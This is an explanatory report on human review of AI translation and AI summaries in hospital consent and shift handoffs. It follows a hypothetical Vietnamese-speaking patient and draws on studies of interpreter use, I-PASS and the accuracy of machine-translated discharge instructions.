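# Human oversight of AI in clinical consent and care handoffs: legal duties, hospital practice and the limits of automated checks

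## What is human-in-the-loop oversight, and where does AI enter consent and handoffs?

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that a person must review an AI output, and can change or reject it, before it takes effect. Hospitals rely on it for a growing share of their paperwork. Software now translates consent forms and discharge instructions, drafts notes from recorded conversations, and produces the summaries that clinicians use when they take over a patient's care. Most of this software uses large language models, which generate text from a written instruction (a prompt) and whatever records the hospital supplies. The text reads smoothly even when it is wrong, so a busy reader can easily miss an error.

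Informed consent is a patient's voluntary agreement to a treatment after a clinician has explained its nature, risks and alternatives in terms the patient understands. A signed form records that agreement and may later serve as evidence, but it cannot replace the explanation. A patient who signs a form she could not understand has not given informed consent.

Translation deals with writing and interpretation with speech, and a person good at one may be poor at the other. US regulations therefore define qualified translators and qualified interpreters separately, and both definitions cover language skill, specialist vocabulary and ethics. US law describes patients who need this help as having limited English proficiency, meaning they cannot use a service effectively in English without it. More than 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well", according to the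 census figure cited in *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025), a study of AI-translated discharge instructions.

A handoff (handover in the UK) is the transfer of information and responsibility for a patient between clinicians, shifts, wards or institutions. Once a ward accepts a patient, its staff are responsible for deciding her care, even if the information about her has not reached them.

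### An invented patient

Mrs. Tran is a hypothetical 72-year-old patient who speaks Vietnamese and reads almost no English. An irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of stroke, so she takes a blood thinner, a drug that slows clotting. Her gastroenterologist proposes to remove a large polyp from her bowel on a Wednesday. Because the drug raises the risk of bleeding, the doctor wants her to take her last tablet before the procedure on Sunday evening. That date depends on her drug, how well her kidneys work and the procedure, so a standard leaflet can't supply it. She consents using a form the clinic translated into Vietnamese. On the Thursday before the procedure, she falls at home and hits her head, and the emergency department admits her to a ward overnight for observation.

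At the end of all this, Mrs. Tran must know when to stop taking her blood thinner, and the ward must know that she takes it. If she stops too late, she may bleed heavily during the procedure, and if she stops too early, she goes without protection against stroke for longer than necessary. A nurse who does not know about the blood thinner may not take a new headache seriously enough, and a doctor who does not know may prescribe a second drug against clots.

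### How information moves in consent

The gastroenterologist explains what the procedure involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are, and gives the date of the last tablet. An interpreter relays the conversation in both directions. A translator puts the form and the preparation instructions into Vietnamese. Mrs. Tran asks her questions, decides and signs, and a member of staff files the form. Days later, at home with no clinician present, she acts on the line about Sunday.

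The form contains both standard wording and free text. A hospital can have the standard wording translated and checked once, then reuse it for years. The last-dose date is free text that someone types for one patient, often on the day of the appointment, so it has no approved Vietnamese version. Machine translation is most tempting for this kind of text. AI can also interpret speech during the conversation and help document it. An ambient scribe, which UK regulators call ambient voice technology, records the conversation and drafts the clinician's note. An error in that note would leave a false account of what the patient heard.

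Providers have so far mostly kept AI translation out of consent discussions. In *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (2026), the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF) describes pilots at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, Contra Costa Health System and the state's Health and Human Services Agency. According to CHCF, early projects like these use AI for lower-risk material, such as previsit instructions, patient education and routine administrative conversations, and to support human interpreters rather than replace them. One reason is that federal rules do not let AI substitute for a qualified interpreter in consent discussions.

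AI use is further along in discharge instructions. LanguageLine, a commercial language service, advertises machine translation with human review that returns short documents in two to four hours. *TranslateExpress will be available via Epic enabling multilingual AVS* presents the service as a way to get discharge papers translated from within the hospital's record system. Two to four hours is quick for a translation bureau but a long wait for a patient who is ready to go home, and the temptation to skip the review is greatest at that point.

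### How information moves in a handoff

Mrs. Tran's stay begins when a triage nurse asks her, through an interpreter, what medicines she takes. An emergency doctor examines her, orders a head scan and writes a note. When the doctor decides to admit her, the emergency doctor usually briefs a ward doctor, and an emergency nurse briefs a ward nurse. The ward team relies on these briefings to prescribe drugs and decide how often to check on her. At the end of the shift, the ward nurse briefs the next nurse. When Mrs. Tran goes home, a doctor writes a discharge summary to tell her family doctor, and the gastroenterologist expecting her on Wednesday, what happened in hospital and what must follow.

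Each account condenses the one before it. If the blood thinner is left out at the emergency department, the night nurse and the family doctor will not find it in anything the ward gives them unless someone goes back to the original chart. HCA Healthcare, a chain of about 190 hospitals, says in *Industry-Leading Innovation Produces Industry-Leading Outcomes* (2026) that the nurse reviews the chart, pulls out the critical details and decides what to pass on. It says that because this depends on individual judgment, nurses vary and can leave things out. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported in July 2025 that HCA had nearly 60,000 handoffs a day.

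AI is now used at every one of these steps. In emergency departments, software from Oracle, which sells electronic health records, combines triage notes, examination findings and recorded conversation into a draft note that the doctor edits and signs. Oracle (2026) announced in March that the software was available in the US for emergency and inpatient care, and that AtlantiCare, a New Jersey provider, was using it in all its emergency departments. For inpatients, the software also uses notes from previous days to draft the next one, so if a clinician misses an error and signs the note, the error can reappear in the next day's draft.

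Oracle's AI tool for nurses can summarize a patient's history and symptoms for the incoming nurse, and has been available in US inpatient settings since September 2026, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses*. Providence, a 51-hospital system, added tools in April 2026 that write an overview of an admission and draft the discharge summary, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence launches 12 Epic AI tools*. Stanford has also piloted a discharge tool, MedAgentBrief, which produces drafts for physician review, as Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* reports.

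### Tools in use

HCA Healthcare developed Nurse Handoff with Google for nursing shift changes. In March 2024, nurses at two hospitals, one near Nashville and one in Orlando, were trying it, according to Healthcare Brew's *HCA Healthcare pilots Google AI to aid handoff documentation* (2024). HCA Healthcare's *Meet the Innovators* (2026) reports that the pilot covered eight hospitals and more than 40 medical and surgical units. The tool generates a shift report with a summary of the stay since admission, a timeline of significant events, and the relevant assessments, laboratory results and imaging. Nurses see the AI summary next to the ordinary chart on a mobile device and can add to it or correct it. HCA Healthcare credits the tool with an 83% reduction in shift-handoff safety events in a 2025 study, but the figure is hard to assess because the company gives neither the number of events nor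 the comparison used.

Epic sells the electronic health record that many large US hospitals use, and its chart summaries reach far more clinicians than any hospital's own tool. In February 2026 Epic reported that clinicians were using its summary feature, Insights, more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. By March more than 85% of its customers used some Epic AI, according to Epic's *Real results right now*.

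*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a summary is produced. Ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tested an early version of the software in August and September 2024. It sent a language model some of the patient's discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient notes, along with a fixed prompt used for every specialty. Everything had to fit within 8,192 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and one physician complained that only two notes had been included. The model dated from March 2023, and current ones can take in far more text. But a tool that uses only part of the chart can still miss information in the rest. If Mrs. Tran's blood thinner appears only in a cardiologist's letter, a summary built from other kinds of notes will not include it, however good the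 model is.

In Stanford's ChatEHR, the clinician selects data sources and a time range, then asks questions about the chart in a chat window inside the record system. The general launch was on September 9, 2025, when about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) became eligible to use it (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*). By July 2026 the system had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, the developers' own page. More than half of its use now comes from automations, which run a fixed prompt over many charts to find, for example, patients who might qualify for hospice care. In 2024 Stanford also piloted draft shift summaries for nurses caring for patients with chest pain, and six nurses rated the drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness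 and harm. None of the seven automations now in operation writes shift summaries.

Duke opened its equivalent, Scout, to 8,306 provider accounts on July 9, 2026, after a randomized trial, a limited launch and a four-month security and governance review. Over the next 29 days, 1,768 people used it for the first time (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*). Each first had to complete a course, which took about 11 minutes on average. Penn Medicine's newer tool had just over 50 users as of January 2026, all in a testing phase (Penn Medicine, *Chart Hero*).

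### Three kinds of check

Hospitals use "oversight" for checks made at different times. Software can check AI-generated text before anyone sees it, a person can check it before it takes effect, and a hospital can audit a sample of outputs afterwards. Only review by a person before use is human-in-the-loop oversight.

A software check looks mainly for omissions, which are clinically important information in the source but missing from the AI text, and hallucinations, which are statements in the AI text that the source does not support. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built a detector for omissions. They used a language model to compare the notes from thousands of past admissions with clinicians' summaries and mark which sentences from the notes the summaries had included. They then trained a smaller model on those marks to predict what a clinician would include. For a new admission,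 the detector ranks every sentence in the notes, keeps the top 100, uses a language model to check whether the AI draft covers each one, and lists those it does not. If clinicians have usually mentioned blood thinners in their summaries, a sentence recording that Mrs. Tran takes them should rank high and appear on the list when the draft omits it. Lin and colleagues have tested the detector on past admissions, not in live care.

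Human oversight can require a person to approve an AI tool's output before it is used. In July 2026, Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami Beach began giving inpatient nurses an Epic tool that turns their spoken findings into chart entries. TechTarget's *After success with physicians, Mount Sinai Medical Center expands ambient AI* reports that hospital policy requires the nurse to review and correct the text before it becomes part of the record. Mount Sinai Medical Center (2026) also tells patients that nothing enters the record without a clinician's approval. The nurse has just examined the patient, so she is well placed to notice a wrong entry.

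Chart summaries usually have no such gate. A doctor on the ward may open one, read it and prescribe without having to sign anything in between, so the only review is whatever checking the doctor chooses to do. Duke and Stanford try to encourage that checking. Stanford stresses in its ChatEHR training video that users must verify outputs before relying on them, and Duke's Scout links every claim in an answer to the note or result behind it. Duke's chief digital officer, Jeffrey Ferranti, told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Duke Health's answer to EHR information overload*, that there "always needs to be a physician in the loop" to validate what Scout produces. The links make a stated claim quick to confirm. They help less when a doctor who has never met Mrs. Tran reads a summary that omits her blood thinner, because there is no link for a drug the summary doesn't mention.

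For translations, the person in the loop has to read both languages and know the medical vocabulary. The gastroenterologist knows that Mrs. Tran's last tablet is due on Sunday but cannot read the Vietnamese sentence meant to tell her. A clinician's approval of that form is therefore a very weak check on the translation. Jessica Jue, a physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, advises colleagues not to use Google Translate or language models unless a certified translator verifies the result, and to go through discharge instructions with a qualified interpreter in real time. Talking with the interpreter also gives the patient a chance to repeat the date back, which reviewing the document alone does not.

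Audits check AI-generated text after clinicians have used it. Stanford took a 10% sample of ChatEHR sessions from September 9 to December 1, 2025, and estimated how often the summaries contained unsupported claims. The method splits each summary into single factual statements and looks for each one in the patient's record. Shah and colleagues use "hallucination" only for statements missing from the record and classify statements that the record contradicts separately; the broader definition above covers both. The method checks only what the summary contains, so it cannot count omissions. For its automations, Stanford also keeps sets of charts with clinician-approved answers and reruns them whenever it changes the underlying model. An audit of this kind can show that a tool has become worse over time, so that the hospital can fix or withdraw it, but it would come too late to affect Mrs. Tran's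 care that night on the ward.

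## How do consent and handoffs fail without AI?

Whether an AI translation or summary is good enough depends partly on what it replaces. For a patient like Mrs. Tran, a machine-translated form may replace an English form that her son explains to her, and an AI summary may replace a hurried briefing that leaves out her blood thinner.

### Consent across a language barrier

*The Impact of Language Barriers on Documentation of Informed Consent* (Schenker, Wang and colleagues, 2007) reviewed charts at a teaching hospital with on-site professional interpreters. It matched each of 74 procedures on Chinese- and Spanish-speaking patients with limited English proficiency to one on an English speaker, by procedure, hospital service and date. In every procedure, a doctor put a needle into the chest, abdomen or lower spine to remove fluid. Consent was fully documented for 53% of the procedures on English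 speakers and 28% of those on patients with limited English.

The researchers counted consent as fully documented if the chart had a note of the discussion and a signed form, but for patients with limited English they also required evidence of interpretation or a form in the patient's own language. That extra requirement may explain some of the gap between the groups. English speakers were still more likely to have a signed form in any language, by 85% to 70%. Doctors noted a consent discussion about equally often in both groups, but many charts for patients with limited English didn't show how the patient could have followed it. *The Impact of Limited English Proficiency on Healthcare Access and Outcomes*, a later review, reports that only 41% of these patients had a form in their language or one that an interpreter had signed. The review also reports that the difference between the groups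 disappeared after statistical adjustment, but the original paper reports the opposite, with English speakers' odds of full documentation about three times as high.

Charts can't show what patients understood. In *Increased Access to Professional Interpreters in the Hospital Improves Informed Consent*, Lee, Pérez-Stable and colleagues (2017) asked patients about this before and after a large academic hospital put an interpreter phone at every bed. The phones let staff reach a professional interpreter in under a minute at any hour. Previously, staff had to book an interpreter for a weekday or fetch a phone from a cart or a locked cabinet. Lee and colleagues counted consent as adequately informed only if the patient reported understanding both the reasons and the risks very well and having had every question answered. Among patients with limited English, 29% met that standard before the phones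 were installed and 54% met it afterwards. Among English speakers, 74% met it, so about a quarter of them also fell short.

The phones probably helped, though it is hard to say how much. Patients in the later group were more confident with medical forms to begin with, and the share who had a professional interpreter when they signed rose only from 30% to 40%. Patients also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it.

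In both periods about a third of these patients signed after a conversation through an untrained interpreter, nearly always a relative. Another 13% to 16% did not share a language with the clinician and had no interpreter. A relative may not know the word for a complication, or may prefer not to mention it, and a clinician who speaks only English will not notice. In *A mixed-methods study on the recruitment of patients from ethnic minority groups*, staff at a London teaching hospital who were seeking consent to research, not treatment, doubted whether professional or family interpreters had relayed the information accurately. In a German survey, *Informed consent in gynecological oncology*, 71% of respondents had at some point resorted to non-professional help, such as translation apps, for consent discussions. The same share lacked the time they thought necessary to discuss cancer surgery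 with patients.

### Forms that patients cannot use

A translated form helps only a patient who can read it. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 37% of the patients with limited English had no schooling beyond elementary school, and 78% were at best "somewhat" confident about filling out medical forms by themselves. Some may have been thinking of English forms, but many would still have struggled with a translation into formal written Chinese or Spanish. A Becker's Hospital Review article, co-written by an employee of an interpreting company, cites national survey figures showing that 34% of adults with limited English who had recently used health care had trouble filling out forms, and 30% had trouble understanding a provider's instructions.

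The systematic review *Readability of Informed Consent Forms for Medical and Surgical Clinical Procedures* found that most readability studies involved highly educated Western populations and usually excluded minority groups. Readability formulas mostly measure the length of words and sentences, so a form can score well while leaving out a serious risk. *Structure and legibility of informed consent for clinical practice in Ecuador* checked the content of 482 forms from 62 institutions and found that only 52% listed all the complications. A faithful translation of an incomplete form would leave out the same complications.

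### The Fresno inspection

In February 2025, inspectors enforcing federal patient-rights rules visited a hospital in Fresno, California, and cited it over four of 13 patients. For three of the four, staff had not obtained consent in a language the patient could understand.

One was a 66-year-old Spanish speaker who signed an English form for a procedure on the blood vessel access for her dialysis. The nurse who took her signature had passed a test for speaking with patients in Spanish but wasn't certified to read or write it, so the department had her work from the English text. Another Spanish speaker signed an English form that lacked the page for recording an interpreter. Neither the nurse who witnessed the signature nor the nurse practitioner who performed the procedure could remember whether anyone had interpreted. When asked why she used the English form, the nurse said, "We always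 do this." The third patient spoke Punjabi and was there to have part of his upper jaw removed because of bone cancer. He signed the general admission consent at 4:55 in the morning, and the space for an interpreter's signature was blank.

The hospital had Spanish consent forms, but a supervisor told the inspectors that staff did not use them very often, and the nurse practitioner had never seen one. The hospital's policy allowed patients to sign English admission papers when no translation existed, provided an interpreter read the form aloud in the patient's language and then signed it. Without the interpreter's signature, nobody can establish later what the patient heard. Similarly, one of the Punjabi speaker's nurses had been talking to him in Punjabi but had not noted this in his records.

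Citations like these are uncommon, but the low citation rate is a poor guide to how often consent goes wrong. Accreditation agencies carried out 4,523 surveys of US hospitals in 2025 and issued 81 citations over informed consent, affecting 1.6% of hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 most common CMS citations in 2025*. Inspectors look at a small number of patients on each visit, and Schenker and colleagues found incomplete documentation in nearly half the charts of English speakers.

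### Handoffs and the I-PASS structure

Following a fixed order can make handoffs more reliable by helping both people notice when something is missing. I-PASS, named for the initials of its five elements, is one of the most studied of these formats.

| Element | What it covers | Mrs. Tran's night on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is and how closely to watch her | Stable, but needs watching: a head injury while on a blood thinner |
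| Patient summary | Why she came in, what has happened since, and the current plan | Fell at home and hit her head; has had a head scan; staying overnight for observation |
| Action list | What the next shift must do | Repeat the neurological checks; ask her, through an interpreter, when she last took the blood thinner |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What could go wrong, and what to do if it does | If she has a new headache or becomes drowsy, call the doctor at once |
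| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver restates the main points and asks questions | The night nurse repeats that Mrs. Tran takes a blood thinner and that a new headache means a call |

Illness severity is a judgment, and the sender may need information that isn't in the chart to make it. Synthesis by receiver, in which the receiver restates what they have heard, takes a conversation because the sender cannot learn from a document what the night nurse has understood.

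*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of I-PASS on children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital, researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Besides a handoff template, the program included a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play for residents (doctors in specialist training), and senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback. Research nurses looked for errors in charts, orders and incident reports five days a week and collected reports from ward nurses and residents. Two physicians then classified each suspected error without knowing which period it came from.

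Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, which are injuries caused by an error, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the change.

The trial had no comparison hospitals, so another change during those months could explain part of the improvement. The research nurses also knew which period they were working in. But harm that no one could have prevented stayed roughly level, at 3.0 and 2.8 events per 100 admissions, which makes it less likely that the nurses had begun to find fewer problems of every kind. Puzzlingly, handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Medication errors, about half of all errors at the start, went from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions, a change that could be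 due to chance. This is discouraging for a patient like Mrs. Tran, whose main risk on the ward involves a drug.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond children's wards. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues examined 705 electronic handoffs in orthopedics (*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 2022). Eight of nine quality measures were still better 18 months after the program began, but readmissions did not change significantly.

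Starmer and colleagues could not tell which part of their program mattered most. An AI tool that drafts handoffs under I-PASS headings supplies the document but not the training, feedback or spoken restatement. A hospital that buys one therefore can't assume it will get the 23% reduction.

### Serious-event reports and malpractice claims

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, collects reports of sentinel events, which are broadly events in care that lead to death, permanent harm or severe harm. It received 1,575 reports for 2024, almost half of them falls (*Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review*, 2025). Poor communication between staff at handoffs made up 6% of the contributing factors in falls, and 3% each in wrong surgery and delayed treatment. "Lack of shared understanding" across the care team made up 7% to 14%, depending on the type of event.

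The handoff percentages are shares of contributing factors, not of events, so a small percentage can still represent many events. Reviewers listed 7,774 factors for 776 falls, or about ten per fall. Six percent of those factors is about 470, so as many as 60% of falls could have involved a handoff problem if each of these factors came from a different fall. The true share could be far lower, and it cannot be calculated from the published figures.

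Some research papers cite larger numbers. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* repeats the claim that ineffective handoffs cause 80% of serious medical errors and two-thirds of sentinel events. Starmer and colleagues, who took the two-thirds figure from Joint Commission data, say more cautiously that communication failures of all kinds, including those at handoffs, contribute to two-thirds of sentinel events.

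These reports also can't reliably show change over time. Most reporting is voluntary, and the Joint Commission warns against drawing conclusions about frequency or trends. In 2024 it extended its definition of patient suicide from deaths within 72 hours of discharge to deaths within seven days, and the number of reported suicides rose from 71 to 122. It will adopt a revised list of events on January 1, 2027 (Joint Commission, 2026), which will complicate comparison again. State systems capture far more events. Pennsylvania alone logged 326,672 incidents and serious events in 2025 (Patient Safety Authority, 2026), though that total includes many less severe events.

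CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals, runs a database called Candello that covers about a third of US malpractice cases. Communication failures contributed to 40% of Candello cases from 2014 to 2024, up from roughly 30% in 2009 to 2013, according to CRICO's *New Candello Report Reveals Communication Failures Between Providers and Patients are Rising* (2025). Of the communication cases, 63% involved a failure between a provider and a patient or family, and 45% a failure between providers, with some involving both. Tremont, writing for CRICO in *Financial Impact of Medical Miscommunication*, lists inadequate informed consent and flawed handoffs among the failures. She reports average defense costs of $79,000 for closed cases with a communication failure and $64,000 for those without.

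Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed 498 randomly chosen Candello malpractice claims. *Improving Patient Handoffs Helps Reduce Malpractice Claims* (2022) reports that 40% of the claims with a communication failure involved a handoff. Senders often failed to convey how ill the patient was or what to do if the patient got worse. One of the researchers, Christopher Landrigan, had also worked on the I-PASS trial.

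Claims come only from patients who believe someone wronged them. A patient who never heard about an alternative treatment may not know there is anything to complain about. Reviewers also judge the communication after they know how the case ended, which can make an ordinary omission look decisive. Claims and sentinel events are good sources for learning how a failure happened, but learning how often failures happen requires examining uneventful cases too, as Schenker's and Starmer's teams did.

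### Which failures could an AI text mend?

Communication about a patient can fail in four ways: nobody collects the information, somebody has it but does not pass it on, somebody passes it on wrongly, or the receiver does not understand it.

AI text can do least about information that nobody collected. If the triage nurse questions Mrs. Tran without an interpreter, her blood thinner may never enter the chart, and no summary of the chart can then supply it. Schenker, Pérez-Stable and colleagues (2011), in *Patterns of Interpreter Use for Hospitalized Patients with Limited English Proficiency*, surveyed 234 Spanish- and Chinese-speaking inpatients. Of these, 57% reported having an interpreter of any kind with the doctor at admission, and only 37% reported having one with nurses. Software might flag an empty medication list, or an irregular heartbeat with no anti-clotting drug listed, and suggest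 that someone ask. Without such a flag, the next reader would have no reason to suspect a gap.

Software is much more likely to help when the information is in the chart but missing from the handoff. It can search notes that a doctor has no time to reread at the end of a shift, and it can include a medication list every time. Machine translation can provide text that the hospital hasn't translated, such as the line with Mrs. Tran's last-dose date. It would have done little for the Spanish speakers in Fresno, because their hospital already had Spanish forms but didn't use them.

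Some of what senders fail to pass on was never written down. Landrigan told Relias Media's *Many ED Malpractice Claims Are Rooted in Poor Communication* that in some claims the sending clinicians had been very worried about a patient and the next team did not realize it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025), emergency clinicians in New York assessed 50 summaries that GPT-4 had written in the I-PASS structure in early 2024. They disagreed eight times with its account of the patient's stability, vital signs or tests so far. Current models are far more capable, but they still have no access to a worry that the doctor did not write down or say aloud, so the sender has to add it.

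AI-written text may remove some of the errors people make when they pass on information, but it may introduce others. A dose that software copies from the record does not depend on anyone's memory, and a written translation spares Mrs. Tran's son from explaining the risk of bleeding in words he may not know. But if the record is wrong, the summary will repeat the mistake. A single wrong word can lead to a wrong surgery. Of the 127 wrong surgeries in the Joint Commission's 2024 reports, 48 were on the wrong side of the body. Whether patients benefit overall depends on how the AI's error rate compares with that of the people it replaces.

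People can misunderstand a text even when it is correct. AI can help by putting a consent form into plainer words or into Vietnamese. But Mrs. Tran may read a perfectly translated instruction to stop the blood thinner on Sunday and be unsure whether to take Sunday's tablet. Someone has to ask her to repeat the plan, just as the night nurse is asked to in I-PASS.

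## How accurate are AI translations of consent and discharge documents?

Machine translation of discharge instructions can come close to professional work in Spanish. In Vietnamese, Mrs. Tran's language, the most careful comparison so far found far more clinically important errors in machine translations than in human ones. Most of the evidence comes from systems that have since been replaced, and researchers have hardly tested machine-translated consent forms.

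### Discharge instructions

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, studied 34 discharge instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Azure AI Translator is a neural machine translation system, built only for translation, and not a large language model. The hospital had tried both kinds of system on two instructions per language. Its language staff preferred the translation system's output, and its informatics leaders worried that a large language model would invent text.

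The researchers split the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Other professional translators, who did not know which version came from the machine, scored each section from 1 to 5 for fluency, adequacy (whether the content was accurate and complete), meaning and severity of errors. A severity score of 1 means an error that harms the patient, 2 one that impairs care and 3 one that delays it. Martos and colleagues counted all three as clinically impactful. In their scoring examples, mistranslating a nasogastric tube (a tube that runs through the nose to the stomach) as a "test tube" scores 1, and mistranslating "changes in sensation" after surgery as "changes in poetry" scores 2.

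| Language | Sections with a clinically impactful error: AI | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with at least one: AI | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the AI was noninferior for adequacy and severity, so the researchers could rule out a gap of 0.2 points or more on the five-point scale. It just missed that standard for meaning, and its Spanish was clearly less fluent. In the other three languages, it was inferior on every measure. This was true in Vietnamese even after the hospital had tuned the system on 433 of its own translated documents.

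Patients take home whole documents, so the last two columns are a better measure of their risk. Although the AI error rate was only 7% per section, about a quarter of the AI-translated Spanish instructions contained at least one error that could affect care. The gap between that 24% and the 12% for professional translations is eight documents against four and could be chance. More than half of the professional Chinese translations also contained at least one such error, which is worse than many people would expect. Some of that may reflect strict grading, since usually only one translator scored each section. But the same translator always scored both versions, so the comparison between AI and professional translations is more reliable than either rate alone.

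Earlier tests showed that accuracy depends heavily on the language. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, asked native speakers to judge translations of 20 common phrases in seven languages. Accuracy ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian, with Vietnamese at 77.5%, according to figures quoted by Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. HealthDay (2024) reported a test of 20 standardized pediatric instructions in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate performed about as well as professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole.

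The evidence on Chinese is mixed. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, report that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got at least 90% of sentences right in both Spanish and Chinese. According to Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond translation*, the figures in Russian were about 89% and 80%, and up to 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. The Chinese result looks much better than the one from Seattle, where half of Chinese sections had an impactful error. But the systems differed, and a section usually has several sentences, any of which can contain the error. Martos and colleagues also used professional translators as judges, who may notice more than the volunteers and bilingual physicians in some earlier studies.

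The best evidence that a large language model might have done better in Seattle comes from a study of Spanish translations. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, 100 randomly chosen instructions that a Boston emergency department had issued in the second half of 2024. All were free text, whereas 27 of the 34 Seattle instructions were templates. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters scored the translations on a five-point scale, where a score of 3 or lower in any domain meant that the text might be unfit for clinical use. Average scores were between 4.8 and 5.0. One reviewer gave one translation a 3 because of its term for "concussion", which the team later accepted as a regional variant. The researchers did not score human translations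 for comparison. They had also refined their prompt on other instructions from the same hospital, so another hospital may not get the same result straight away.

Evidence on language models is thin for other languages. Wu and colleagues tested the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Emergency physicians wrote four sets of instructions, each 65 to 109 words long, and one professional translator per language scored the results in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. The average scores were close: 3.79 out of 5 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate. The translators marked some Copilot and Google Translate output in Albanian and Portuguese as potentially harmful, often because an abbreviation was mistranslated or unexplained. They marked none of ChatGPT-4's output as potentially harmful, and none of the Vietnamese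 output from any tool.

That result is more encouraging for Mrs. Tran than the Seattle figures, but it is based on 12 Vietnamese translations of four short texts. With no harmful errors in 12 documents, the true rate could still be as high as one in five.

### Newer models

*Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (Li, Zhou and colleagues), a pilot study at Monash University in Australia, was published in April 2026 but tested language models from 2024. It compared GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with Google Translate, Microsoft Bing Translator and DeepL. A palliative care clinician wrote two fictional summaries, a simple one for a patient and a technical one for other doctors, and the tools translated them into Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese. Software then scored each translation on its similarity to a professional one.

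The dedicated translation tools generally outscored the language models. Chinese scores fell sharply on the technical text, where Gemma 2 dropped from 0.52 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. No person read the translations for errors, so the number of dangerous errors is unknown. The translation company had also used AI for the first draft of its Arabic reference, so a tool may have scored well in Arabic partly because its output resembled that of the tool that wrote the draft.

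The newest systems in a published test of AI medical translation are from late 2025. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 to translate 22 patient leaflets about vaccines and cancer into eight languages. Software translated each result back into English and measured how close its meaning was to the original. The average scores were 0.954 for Spanish, 0.953 for Vietnamese and 0.955 for Haitian Creole, where anything above 0.90 counts as high.

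Those figures are weak evidence that the gap between languages has closed, or that the models have improved, although they probably have improved a good deal. Professional translations of the same leaflets scored 0.92 to 0.94 on the same measure, below Claude Opus 4.5's 0.987, and the professionals were probably not that much less accurate. A literal translation, once translated back into English, matches the original more closely than a natural one does. When the researchers instead compared the AI output with the professional translations, using a different score, widely used languages scored higher (0.88) than Tagalog and Haitian Creole (0.84). The leaflets are also public, in English and in translation, so the models may have been trained on them. Shuffling the sentences changed most results little, which suggests that memorization was not the main explanation. Still, public leaflets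 are a different kind of text from a note that a gastroenterologist has just written for one patient.

### Consent documents

The closest test of consent material is a London study, *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues, 2026). Bengali-speaking volunteers imagined helping a relative with myeloma, a blood cancer, and each read an information booklet translated into Bengali by either Google Translate or a professional. Independent assessors, who did not know which version was which, found 11 errors in the Google version that completely changed the meaning or made the text unusable, compared with one in the professional version. One mistranslation turned a statement that the medicine would help kill as many myeloma cells as possible into an instruction for the patient to kill them.

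Yet readers understood the two booklets about equally poorly. Only 16% of those given the machine translation and 15% of those given the professional one understood that the treatment prolongs life but does not cure the disease. Because so few readers understood either booklet, the trial was unlikely to detect harm from the worse translation.

A week or two later, 91 of the volunteers had a simulated consent discussion with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Of those given a professionally translated bilingual form, 60% understood that the treatment was not a cure, compared with 35% of those given an English form. Hibbs and colleagues suggest that the interpreters may have been able to read difficult terms aloud from the form instead of translating them on the spot. This is good evidence for giving patients translated forms, but the researchers did not test machine-translated ones.

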